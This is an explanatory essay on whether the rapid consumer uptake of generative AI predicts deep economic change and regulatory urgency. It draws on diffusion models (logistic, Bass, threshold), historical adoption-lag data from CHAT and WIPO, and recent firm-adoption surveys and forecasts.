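# Does fast consumer uptake of AI predict deep economic change, and how much time does it leave regulators?

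## What the question asks

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code or other content on request. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, brought them to the general public. Economists call the spread of a technology among people, firms or countries its diffusion, and they have measured it for technologies including hybrid corn, railways and mobile phones.

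For most of the last two centuries, new technologies spread slowly. The World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, estimates in its *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* that the telegraph and the car each took around four decades to reach countries around the world. ChatGPT had users in virtually every country within days. Bick, Blandin and Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* that Americans took up generative AI faster than they had taken up the personal computer or the internet.

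The contrast between ChatGPT and older technologies compares two different measures. It does not, on its own, establish that firms will soon rebuild their work around AI, that productivity will soon rise, that the economy will soon depend on AI, or that governments therefore have little time to write rules, though these conclusions may be right. For the older technologies, WIPO estimated an adoption lag, the years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a given country. No country could send telegrams until somebody had put up a line and learned to operate it, so arrival already implied considerable investment. ChatGPT ran on an internet and on devices that people already had. WIPO's *How do new technologies diffuse?*, the opening chapter of the same report, describes the chatbot's first users as people who had "accessed and experimented with" it. That is evidence of very fast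 access, which involves much less than building a telegraph network.

### The chain of links

The inference from quick uptake to quick economic change runs through six links:

1. Individuals use AI, at home or at work.
2. Firms adopt it in some part of their business.
3. Firms integrate it deeply, redesigning core processes around it.
4. Productivity rises, so that an hour of work yields more.
5. The economy comes to depend on AI.
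6. Rules come into force, either before the fifth link or after it.

Any of these can be fast or slow regardless of the others, as early evidence already shows. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, reports that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, while about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. Part of that gap arises because the first figure counts a two-person bakery the same as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses a Census Bureau survey from around the same time, reports 18% adoption when firms are counted equally and 32% when they are weighted by employment. The remaining gap probably comes partly from people who use AI at work without their employer counting it as the firm's use, though differences between the surveys may explain some of it.

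In that Census survey, 57% of the adopting firms used AI in three or fewer business functions. *Barriers to GenAI Integration During Large-Scale Agile Transformation* (2026) illustrates this limited use with interviews from one organisation in the middle of a reorganisation. Interest was high throughout, but the firm as a whole had not made AI part of everyday work. One employee likened the tools to having a crowd of consultants on hand, while another could see hardly any use for them in their own job.

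Time saved does not automatically become output either. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) uses a representative survey of Korean workers to estimate that AI saves its users 3.8% of their time. They mostly used that time to make their working day less intense.

The links don't have to come in order. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues in the slides for a talk that most knowledge work now runs through the internet, yet the internet has had only a small effect on productivity (Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*). If Narayanan is right, a country can come to depend on a technology that never had much effect on its productivity figures, and a regulator who waits for those figures to move may wait too long.

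Regulation can come before or after a technology reaches users. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, which comes before farmers plant the seed commercially. OpenAI needed no comparable approval to put ChatGPT online. Regulation can also affect how quickly a technology spreads. South African farmers planted modified cotton on 80% of the country's cotton land within five years, compared with roughly ten in the United States, and WIPO partly credits a streamlined approval process.

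### The basic terms

Much of the disagreement about AI's speed comes from people using "adoption" to mean different things. The most useful distinction is between the extensive margin, which is how many people, firms or countries use a technology at all, and the intensive margin, which is how much those users use it. In *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* (2026), Menéndez, Fink and Raffo give the example of household electricity. Connecting another house to the grid for lighting raises the extensive margin, while plugging a refrigerator into a house that already has lights raises the intensive margin. They argue that the large productivity gains come with more intensive use.

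People can adopt a technology widely and still use it lightly for a long time. Comin and Mestieri (2018), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere*, found that countries differed widely both in how late technologies reached them and in how intensively they then used them. Generative AI shows the same split among individuals. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* tracks surveys in which 62% of respondents were using generative AI by May 2026, but only a quarter of users reported using it every day.

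Firm adoption means that a firm uses AI in at least one part of its business, however slightly. An estate agency counts if its office manager has a chatbot tidy up emails. The Census Bureau used to ask American businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", which left out such small chores. In November 2025 it began to ask about use "in any business function", as the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains. Comparisons across that date therefore reflect the new wording as well as any change in firms' use of AI.

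Deep integration is the use of AI in core processes that a firm has redesigned around it. An online shop has adopted AI if a clerk asks a chatbot to polish a reply to an angry customer. Deep integration would mean rebuilding the returns process so that software reads the complaint, checks the order and issues the refund, leaving the clerk only the unusual cases. To do that, the shop has to clean up its order data, decide who answers for a wrong refund and retrain its staff. Economists call this work complementary investment, and most of the delay tends to occur while firms do it. WIPO similarly observes that a manufacturer adopting robots has to buy the machines and also acquire the skills to program them, maintain them and fit them into production.

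Systemic dependence means that important functions across many organisations cannot run without AI, or without one AI provider, and cannot move elsewhere in tolerable time. Few people think about undersea cables, but they create a similar dependence: they carry over 99% of international data traffic, and damage to them is among the most common causes of internet shutdowns. The number of users is a poor guide to this kind of dependence. Millions of people who lost a chatbot for a week might be irritated but could write their own emails. The harm would be much worse if a few dozen banks lost a model they all relied on for fraud checks, even though those banks would add very little to a count of users.

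The governance window is the time left to put effective rules in force before systemic dependence, or some other harm that is hard to reverse, sets in. A town council can move a planned road cheaply while the land is still a field, but once houses are built there, it has to demolish them to make the same change. Whether regulators have enough time depends on how the window compares with the rule lag, the time from the first sign of a problem to a rule in force. If dependence is six years away and a rule takes four, a regulator who sees the first sign today has two years to spare. If dependence is three years away, the rule arrives a year late even if work starts at once.

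### Two readings of a fast start

On one reading, record uptake means that every later step toward economic change will be fast too. Anthropic (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, gives a version of this argument. It attributes the speed of uptake to AI's usefulness, its use of existing digital infrastructure and the ease of typing a request without training, and it expects rapid improvement in the models to reinforce all three. It says firms are adopting AI along the same path as earlier technologies, but on "shorter timelines and with greater intensity". Anthropic sells AI to firms, so it has an interest in this being true, but the research group Epoch AI agrees that uptake is fast. Its *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that Americans are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies. On this reading, regulators need to act quickly. The World Economic Forum (2025)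 calls it a systemic risk that the world is deploying AI faster than it can govern it.

A more careful form of the argument puts less weight on sign-ups. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, set it out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI system might adapt to the firm it works in, learn on the job and clear the obstacles to its own deployment, while competition pushes firms and countries to let it. If so, the decades that earlier technologies needed are a bad guide to how long AI will take. This argument is about future systems, so the download figures of 2022 and 2023 do little to support or undermine it.

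There is some evidence that use is deepening as well as widening. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, though the sample leaves out people who opened an account and sent nothing in the first 28 days. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines organisations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, and measures the model's output in tokens, the word fragments in which it writes. Total output in March 2026 was about 7 times its June 2025 level, and output for firms that were already customers in June 2025 was nearly 4 times as high. About half the growth therefore came from existing customers using more. This is real growth on the intensive margin, but tokens measure the amount of text produced, which would also rise if the model merely gave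 longer answers. The paper, most of whose authors work for OpenAI, concludes that firms are still learning how to build AI into their workflows.

On the other reading, we can learn little about the slow work of reorganising firms from the uptake of a free app. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote the best-known statement of this view in a 2025 essay and defended it in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They describe a long causal chain between what AI can do and what it does to society. In his slides, Narayanan puts separate speed limits on the steps: products have to become reliable, people have to learn to use them, and organisations, laws and norms have to change. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, applies this to law firms. Building a new language model is invention, building a legal research tool on top of it is innovation,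 and diffusion happens only when law firms adopt the tool en masse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is spreading unusually fast in the sense that matters. They argue that "deployment is not diffusion" and criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Facebook or Netflix. Social networks grow slowly at first because they are of little use until a user's friends join, and Netflix charged a subscription. Two months is also too short for people to have changed how they work. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their essay, quotes their objection that the comparison with the personal computer ignores hours of use and the high cost of a computer. They cite an estimate that generative AI accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of American work hours in 2024, even though 40% of adults had used it.

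An example in Narayanan and Kapoor's own guide weakens their case. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign of how slowly people change their habits. But they add that GPT-5, which chooses the model for the user, dramatically raised the use of thinking models. OpenAI had removed the bottleneck by changing a default, and users didn't have to learn anything. It is unclear how many of the bottlenecks inside firms could be removed this way.

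The slow reading still calls for governments to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor expect profound effects, which they think nobody can foresee in detail, and they want institutions that can respond quickly to surprises. They claim that the long chain gives governments many places to intervene.

I think the two sides disagree about whether the causes of the fast start also apply to the later links. WIPO's explanation is that language models could use existing infrastructure, while electric cars had to wait for charging stations. An insurer's claims department has no ready-made equivalent of the internet, but its software suppliers can add AI to products the insurer already runs. To that extent, the first link's advantage may reach the second and even part of the third.

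### What would tell the readings apart

More sign-ups would not settle the dispute, since both sides expect them. Productivity statistics will not help much for some years either. Sarma and colleagues point out that flat national figures are equally consistent with slow AI integration and with the early part of a productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity dips while firms make complementary investments and rises afterwards.

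The intervals between links are more informative. The evidence for the fast reading would be stronger if firms that adopted AI in 2025 spread it across their business functions in fewer months than firms that adopted it in 2023. The average across all adopters can hide this because each wave of new adopters starts with one or two uses and lowers it, so the comparison has to follow fixed groups of firms over time, as Chatterji and colleagues did for tokens. The evidence would be stronger still if AI systems began to do the installation work. People now do much of it. OpenAI, for example, sends its own engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to the customer's needs. Deep integration that spread while such teams shrank would be hard to reconcile with the slow reading.

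The slow reading becomes more plausible if the number of users levels off while hours of use stay low, or if most adopters still use AI in three or fewer functions several years after they began. Generative AI use in Korea is roughly twice the American level, according to *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*. If early uptake predicts later change, Korean firms should reorganise sooner than American ones, and the effects should appear sooner in Korean output. Korean workers have so far used their gains to make the workday easier, which counts mildly against that prediction, though this finding comes from a single early survey.

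Sarma and colleagues warn that if very capable systems arrive in the late 2020s, regulators may have to make their most consequential decisions before the evidence on diffusion is available. They recommend preparing for several outcomes at once.

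## What an early adoption curve can and cannot predict

Regulators who have to act before the evidence on diffusion arrives can extend the adoption curve they already have. Economists have fitted such curves since the 1950s, but mostly to technologies that had nearly finished spreading, and extending a curve from its first few points is much harder.

### The logistic curve

The classic study concerns American corn. Hybrid corn is seed from a controlled crossing of specially bred parent lines, and from the 1930s it displaced the older varieties. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, collected the share of corn acreage that farmers planted with hybrid seed, year by year, in 31 states and 132 smaller districts. Almost everywhere the share rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. He summarised each of these S shapes with a logistic curve:

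P = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

P is the share at time t, e is the constant of about 2.718, and K is the ceiling where the share settles. The speed of growth is set by b, while a moves the whole curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The share grows by b × P × (1 − P/K) a year, so growth depends both on how much farmers already plant and on how far the share is below the ceiling.

At a speed of 1, the share takes four years to climb from 12% to 88% of its ceiling, and at a speed of 0.5 it takes eight. Iowa's speed was 1.02, and hybrid seed there went from 6% of the acreage in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Alabama's speed was 0.51, and it did not reach a tenth of its ceiling until about 1948.

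Griliches explained most of these differences by profit. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) reports that hybrids yielded roughly 15 to 20% more than older varieties in most places. That percentage gain meant many more bushels on rich land than on poor land, and farmers on rich land switched faster. In the dry western parts of Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, hybrid seed was profitable only on the better or irrigated fields, and the share planted with hybrids settled at 30 to 60%.

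Southern farmers appeared slow to adopt hybrid corn because there was hardly any good hybrid seed for their land until the mid-1940s. Griliches called hybrid corn "a method of inventing", and breeders had to repeat the work for each locality. ChatGPT needed no such local adaptation, which is one reason its adoption began almost everywhere at once. Integrating AI deeply into firms looks more like the corn case, since someone has to fit the system to each firm's records and procedures.

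Griliches estimated the ceiling, K, for each series by plotting the data on special graph paper and trying different values until the points fell on a straight line. He then fitted the curve to the data between 5% and 95% of that ceiling. This method requires a nearly complete curve, so he did not estimate his ceilings from early data. He called the result a "summary device" and did not claim it could forecast.

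Griliches may have set some of the ceilings too low, even with nearly complete curves. He put Louisiana's at 53% and those of Mississippi and South Carolina at 60%, but three years later he wrote that the South was still moving towards 70 to 80%. He warned that a ceiling is "not unique or constant", because better hybrids or a better market for corn can raise it.

### Two curves that start alike

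Two technologies could each be used by 3% of firms today and have a speed of 1 a year, yet one could stop at 30% of firms and the other at 90%.

| Years from now | Ceiling of 30% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 7.0% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 13.5% | 18.3% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 36.8% |
| 5 | 28% | 75% |

After one year, the gap between the two technologies is 0.7 percentage points. That is too small to detect with a random survey of 1,000 firms, which has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way at that level of adoption. After five years, one technology is a niche product and the other is nearly universal.

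This is because the ceiling enters the growth formula only through the term 1 − P/K, the fraction of the eventual market still open. At 3% use, that fraction is 0.90 under the low ceiling and 0.97 under the high one, so the two technologies grow at almost the same rate. The ceiling noticeably slows growth only once adoption gets close to it, and by then much of the growth is over.

The example also makes forecasting look easier than it is, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the speed. In practice the forecaster has to estimate both speed and ceiling from the same few points, and a higher speed can have much the same early effect as a higher ceiling. A technology with a ceiling of 30% and a speed of 1.14 reaches 7.7% after one year, the same as the technology heading for 90%. After two years the first is at 15.6% and the second at 18.3%, a smaller gap than the table shows.

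Griliches estimated that hybrid corn spread at the same speed, 0.45, in Kansas and Louisiana, but he put the ceiling at 94% in Kansas and 53% in Louisiana, so equal speeds did not lead to equal outcomes.

Forecasters can estimate the ceiling of an adoption curve more easily once it has passed its midpoint. A logistic curve grows fastest at half its ceiling, so they can double the adoption level at which growth peaked. This works only if the curve is logistic, and therefore symmetric. Trajtenberg, in *The Diffusion of Innovations*, used the spread of CT scanners to argue that assuming a logistic curve from the outset can badly bias the estimates. Forecasters can also mistake a temporary lull in growth for the midpoint.

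### Contagion and thresholds

An S-curve can fit adoption data well even when the reason for that shape is unknown. In one family of models, adoption spreads like a contagion. People who would benefit from a technology do not adopt it at first because they have not heard of it or do not trust it, and they learn about it from those who already use it.

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the best-known model of consumer product adoption in 1969. In the Bass model, non-users adopt at a rate of p + qF, where F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, p measures outside influence such as advertising and news coverage, and q measures imitation. With p at 0.02 and q at 0.5, that rate is 2% a year at launch and 27% a year once half the eventual users have adopted. New adoptions at any moment, as a share of eventual users, are (p + qF) × (1 − F). If p is zero, adoption spreads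 only by imitation and follows a logistic curve with speed q.

The Bass model gives a second reason for caution about fast starts. A product with p and q both at 0.1 and a product with p at 0.08 and q at 0.5 each have about 10% of their eventual users after one year. After five years the first has 46% and the second has 70%, because imitation, which q measures, has had time to work. ChatGPT was free and constantly in the news, which suggests a high p, so a forecaster can learn little about q from its first two months. The forecaster also has to supply the number of eventual users, so the ceiling problem remains.

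Threshold models explain adoption without contagion. Each firm compares its own gain from the technology with its own cost and adopts once the gain is larger. Because firms differ, they adopt at different times as costs fall. Economists often call these probit models, after the statistical method for yes-or-no choices.

Suppose that the gain from redesigning a process around AI averages $100,000 across firms and follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $25,000. If the redesign costs $150,000, about 2% of firms gain enough to adopt. If the cost then falls by $25,000 a year, 16% have adopted after one year, 50% after two and 84% after three. Adoption follows an S-curve even though each firm decides without regard to what the others do.

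If the cost instead stops falling at $125,000, adoption stays at 16% permanently, even though the first two readings match those of the technology that reached 84%. Under a contagion model, the 16% who had adopted would keep persuading the rest. A forecaster who believes in contagion should therefore count users, while one who believes in thresholds should track what adoption costs and what it brings in.

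The two mechanisms can also work together. In Stokey's *Technology diffusion* (2021), the cost of adopting falls as a technology improves, so early users bring in a broader group by lowering that cost rather than by spreading the word. *Technology Diffusion*, a survey by Comin and Mestieri (2013), lists two further explanations for an S-shaped curve. A technology may gain legitimacy as more people use it, until competition for resources limits its spread. Or firms may experiment with several options and then copy whichever one the pioneers chose. Since all of these produce similar curves, the shape alone cannot identify the cause.

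The corn data show signs of both mechanisms. Farmers doubted the new seed, and almost none planted their whole acreage with it the first time, which suggests that learning mattered. But Griliches found that profitability explained much of the regional variation in adoption speed, and that measures of living standards did not help explain the differences between states. He thought personality, education and status might still determine which farmers adopted first. He conceded that "poor people" and "poor corn" were hard to separate because they mostly occurred in the same places.

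### When consumer uptake predicts firm uptake

Threshold models can help show how much the popularity of chatbots implies about firms. Firms face some of the same barriers to adoption as consumers. They have to pay for the product, know that it exists and have people who can use it. Uptake by millions of consumers shows that the price is low and the product is easy to use. Employees who use a chatbot in their own time also learn how it works without the firm paying to train them. These may be nearly the only barriers for a five-person design studio that wants help drafting proposals, so consumer uptake should be a good guide to whether the studio will adopt a chatbot.

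Other costs fall on organizations but not on people using AI at home. A hospital that wants AI to draft discharge letters has to make complementary investments, as the online shop does when it rebuilds its returns process, but someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe does not. A million more people asking for recipes would not change the hospital's costs, so their use would add almost nothing to a forecast of when the hospital will adopt AI.

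Differences between industries suggest that these firm-specific factors are large. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, uses data from Ramp, a corporate card and bill payment company, on the share of its American business customers that pay for AI in a given month. That share varies much more by industry than by firm size. Software and publishing have the highest shares, with finance close behind, and hotels and restaurants have the lowest. Hotel managers read the same headlines as software managers and can buy the same subscriptions at the same price, so price and awareness do not easily explain the gap. Contagion could still explain it if managers learn mainly from others in their own trade, which would let an early lead persist for years.

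JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* found that small firms founded in 2025 reached a 10% adoption rate within six months, while those founded in 2019 took more than six years. Much of that difference arises because ChatGPT did not exist for the older firms' first three years or so, but even counting from late 2022, they took several times as long. This is consistent with reorganisation costs slowing adoption, since new firms have no old routines to replace. But the founders of 2025 may also have been keener on AI, or have started the kinds of business that use it most.

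Consumer uptake can even lower the number of paying firms. An employee who already has a free chatbot at home may use it at work, which gives the employer less reason to buy one. The St. Louis Fed cautions that the Ramp series, which relies on payment data, misses free tools and AI features inside other software. The share of firms that pay for AI could therefore level off well below the share that use it.

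### Once intensity counts, the S often disappears

The logistic curve fits the extensive margin, the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also included the intensive margin, or how much each user uses the technology. They assembled records of about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries over two centuries and concluded that, with the intensive margin included, technologies "do not diffuse in a logistic way".

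The share of people who hold a bank card, for example, cannot exceed 100%, but the number of payments each holder makes can keep rising long after everyone has a card.

Comin and Mestieri counted how often the logistic curve fails on such measures, using data on 5,678 pairs of one technology and one country. They excluded 1,291 pairs because the records covered only the late, nearly straight part of the curve, and 466 because the technology had become obsolete, as sailing ships did. The logistic curve fit poorly in 53% of the remaining 3,921 pairs.

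The most common failure, in 1,098 country-technology pairs, was a ceiling that kept rising, as it did for cars, televisions, personal computers and cash machines. In other pairs, the fitted curve implied that a country had adopted the technology before it was invented. In Tanzania, where the population grew faster than the number of cars, the estimated adoption speed for cars per person was negative.

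Comin and Mestieri found that adoption curves, plotted on a logarithmic scale, rise steeply at first and then bend towards a steady growth rate instead of forming an S. Electricity output in the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Kenya looks like the same curve, shifted sideways and downwards for each country. The sideways shift reflects how late the technology arrived, and the downward shift reflects how lightly the country uses it. Comin and Mestieri estimate the two shifts separately, and the date a technology arrives in a country does not determine how intensively the country will eventually use it.

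Even an S-curve that closely fits the share of firms using AI would not show how much those firms use it. Hours of use, spending and the number of redesigned processes have no ceiling at 100%, and a bend in the curve would not show where they will level off.

### Epoch AI's forecast for 2028

In mid-2025 Epoch AI estimated from Ramp's payment data that the share of American businesses paying for AI was approaching 40%. It fitted an S-curve to the data and projected a share of about 80% by 2028. Epoch called the fit naive and listed factors it left out, including regulation, a shortage of know-how, limits on computing power and the reorganisation that firms would need.

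Comparing this forecast with later data requires knowing its value for today. If the ceiling is 100%, a logistic curve that passes through 40% in mid-2025 and reaches 80% at the start of 2028 is at about 62% in October 2026. If it reaches 80% only at the end of 2028, it is at about 56%.

Ramp published an adoption figure of 55.9% for September 2026 (Benaich 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), and its lead economist reported 56.8% for October (Kharazian 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). At face value, these figures put adoption at the bottom of the forecast range.

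However, Ramp's unadjusted figure makes the forecast look better than it should. Ramp has unusually many technology and finance firms among its customers, so Epoch reweighted the data to match the mix of industries in the American economy, which lowers the number. Ramp's *OpenAI growth rebounds following GPT-5 launch* (2025) gives an unadjusted 43.3% for July 2025, around when Epoch's weighted estimate was still below 40%. If that gap of three or four points has persisted, the weighted share is now about 53 or 54%, below even the slower of the two paths.

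Ramp also changed its method in June 2026, partly to capture more of what large companies spend on OpenAI and Anthropic (Ramp, *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?*). The change probably raised the later readings, so the published figures probably overstate growth since 2025.

Ramp's own series rose from 43.3% to 56.8% in fifteen months, ignoring the change of method. A logistic curve through those two points, again with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 69% at the start of 2028 and 77% at the end, and passes 80% in the spring of 2029. On this evidence, Epoch's forecast was somewhat too high, but it could still come close. Small differences in monthly growth add up over two years. Ramp's share grew by 0.66 points in September and by 1 point in October. Repeating the September gain every month would bring the share to 74% at the end of 2028, and repeating the October gain would bring it to 83%.

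Adoption rose much less smoothly between the two readings than a logistic curve would. In June 2025, at about the time of Epoch's forecast, Mousicos (2025) reported in *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* that Ramp's series had stopped rising after ten months of growth. Anyone who thought adoption was nearing its ceiling would have put that ceiling at little more than 40%, half of what Epoch forecast for 2028 from the same company's data. Late that year, Ramp published a post by Kharazian headlined *Business AI adoption flatlines*. By March 2026 the share was 50.4%, according to Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026).

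New products seem to have ended the second pause. OpenAI's share of businesses levelled off late in 2025, as the FRED Blog notes, while Anthropic's growth accelerated sharply in early 2026 and made it the most widely paid-for provider that Ramp tracks. Griliches had allowed for this, writing that better hybrids could raise a ceiling. A curve fitted to the 2025 data could not have accounted for products that did not yet exist. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) described adoption growth as slowing again in August 2026, and the larger gain in October is too recent to show whether the August slowdown was a third pause or the start of a lasting one.

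Even an accurate forecast of this series would predict only the share of businesses that pay for AI at least once in a month. In October the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while the top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200, and Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses bring in 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. When Ramp overhauled its index, it shifted the focus to spending per employee, saying that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". Spending per employee is closer to what regulators need to know about dependence, but Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that the logistic curve fails for this kind of measure.

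## What two centuries of adoption data show

For each technology, the sideways shift in a country's adoption curve measures how late the technology arrived, and the downward shift measures how lightly the country uses it. Researchers have estimated both for technologies going back to the eighteenth century, so their results can be used to test whether technologies that arrive quickly are also used heavily.

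### The CHAT dataset

The estimates rest on the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology (CHAT) dataset. *The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes yearly records of 104 technologies in 161 countries, which begin in the early nineteenth century for the oldest technologies and end in 2003. Some series measure equipment, such as the tonnage of sailing ships. Others measure output, such as the tons of steel made in a particular kind of furnace, or count users, such as households that subscribe to cable television.

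Healthcare accounts for 44 of the 104 technologies in the data, and rich countries kept far better records. The 2026 working paper behind WIPO's flagship report uses 31 technologies selected for their broad coverage, but it has data on only about 12 of them for the average African country, compared with nearly 30 for the average rich one.

Few of the series measure the share of firms or farms that had adopted a technology, as Griliches's corn data did. Measuring that share requires data on individual adopters, and Comin and Hobijn point out that such data existed for only a few countries half a century after Griliches. A statistics office can count a country's tractors much more easily than it can survey every farmer. But the count rises both when a farm buys its first tractor and when it buys a second, so it combines how many farms have tractors (the extensive margin) with how many each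 farm has (the intensive margin).

### Two ways a country's curve can differ

In its simplest form, the model that economists fit to these counts is

m = β₁ + β₂t + β₃ ln(t − τ − D)

Here m is the logarithm of the amount of the technology a country uses in year t, τ is the year of invention, and D is the adoption lag. The term in brackets is the number of years since the technology arrived. β₁ sets the height of the curve, β₂ is a steady long-run growth rate, and β₃ sets how sharply the curve bends. The full version also adjusts for national income.

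The logarithm makes the curve steep at the start because it raises the growth rate by β₃ divided by the number of years since the technology arrived. If β₃ is 1, a technology that arrived ten years ago grows 10 percentage points a year faster than its long-run trend, and one that arrived fifty years ago grows only 2 points faster. An economist can therefore estimate when a technology arrived from how steeply its curve is still rising, without any record of the first machine. If two countries are identical except that one has a lag 20 years longer, that country reaches every level of use 20 years later.

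In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2008), an early version of their 2010 article, Comin and Hobijn used the shape of each country's tonnage curve to estimate when it adopted steam and motor merchant ships. The American curve was already fairly flat in the first records, which implied adoption in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent. Steeper curves implied adoption in 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. The model handles upheaval badly. It explains only 14% of the variation in Japanese tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed almost the whole Japanese merchant fleet.

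The second number is the difference in height between countries' adoption curves that remains after accounting for the lag. Two countries may have received the telephone in the same year, yet one may for decades have twice as many lines relative to the size of its economy. Economists call this difference the intensity of use and measure it against the average of 17 rich countries. It is broader than the intensive margin for firms. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, the manuscript of their 2018 article, define it to include both how many producers use a technology and how much each of them uses, so low telephone intensity could mean that few firms have telephones or that many firms have one each.

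Separating the two numbers requires assuming that a technology's curve bends the same way in every country. Comin and Mestieri tested this assumption by letting the bend vary by country, and in 94% of cases they could not reject the hypothesis that it was the same.

### Lags of about four decades, and falling

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Comin and Mestieri found an average of 42 years for 25 technologies in 139 countries. WIPO added solar power, wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network, for a total of 31 technologies, and found an average of 41 years, again in 139 countries.

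The agreement among the three studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three draw on CHAT and use versions of the same method, and WIPO adapted Comin and Mestieri's code. The drop from 45 years to 41 does not show acceleration, because each study covers a different set of technologies.

The 41-year average is also a poor forecast for any particular technology. WIPO estimates that mechanical spindles for spinning thread took 117 years to reach the average country, electricity 49, personal computers 14, the internet 6 and 4G mobile networks 2. It attributes 44% of the variation in lags to differences between technologies and only 14% to differences between countries, with the rest either shared between the two or unexplained.

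The date of invention accounts for much of the difference in adoption lags between technologies. WIPO finds that the lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, which halves it roughly every 62 years. Comin and Hobijn (2008) find that countries adopt a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so the speed-up started long before the internet or postwar globalisation. Comin and Hobijn add that it cannot continue forever, since a lag cannot fall much below zero.

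Adoption lags have shortened faster in poorer countries. For each year later that a technology was invented, its lag was 1.22% shorter in developing economies and 0.68% shorter in advanced ones, according to WIPO. Comin and Mestieri found the same pattern with a smaller difference. Inventions from before 1950 often reached Hong Kong, South Korea, Singapore and Taiwan later than sub-Saharan Africa, but these four economies adopted inventions from after 1950 about as fast as rich countries did.

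When technologies spread slowly, governments in many countries had time to study the accidents of earlier adopters and copy the rules that had worked. Comin and Hobijn estimate that Nigeria adopted modern merchant ships almost a century and a half after the United States. The average country's lag was about two years for 4G and a matter of days for ChatGPT, so nearly every regulator had to deal with ChatGPT at the same time, without a foreign precedent to copy.

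### Fast arrival has not meant deep use

Intensity has changed much less than the adoption lag. Across all countries, WIPO finds that intensity rises by about 0.11% for each year later a technology was invented. Over a century that adds up to a 12% increase, while the lag falls by 67%. The date of invention accounts for 47% of the variation in lags (measured in logarithms) and less than 1% of the variation in intensity.

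Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in intensity had widened. For each year later that a technology appeared, its use in non-Western countries relative to Western ones was 0.5% lower. WIPO also finds a decline for inventions from before 1990, of 0.29% for each later year of invention in developing economies. Its overall trend is flat because the three mobile networks, the only later inventions in its data, offset that decline.

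The table compares lag and intensity for ten of WIPO's technologies. Intensity is the average across all countries with a usable estimate, as a percentage of the rich-country level. The last column shows how many of the country estimates WIPO judged good enough to keep.

| Technology | Invented | Average lag (years) | Intensity of use | Usable estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% | 25 of 34 |
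| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% | 73 of 118 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% | 60 of 121 |
| Fertiliser | 1910 | 48 | 95% | 20 of 117 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 50% | 63 of 64 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% | 71 of 73 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% | 43 of 45 |
| 3G | 2001 | 7 | 98% | 43 of 87 |
| 4G | 2009 | 2 | 135% | 32 of 54 |

The internet reached the average country eight times faster than electricity did, yet the average country uses both at a little under half the rich-country level. Fertiliser appears to have arrived slowly and left almost no gap in use, but that result is fragile because it rests on only 20 of 117 countries. Comin and Mestieri had usable fertiliser estimates for 92 countries and found a lag of 43 years and an intensity of 38%.

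Spindles are a safer example of a technology that arrived slowly and was then used heavily. Comin and Mestieri report a lag of 130 years and an intensity of 83% for spindles, compared with 6 years and 47% for the internet, so the contrast holds in both studies.

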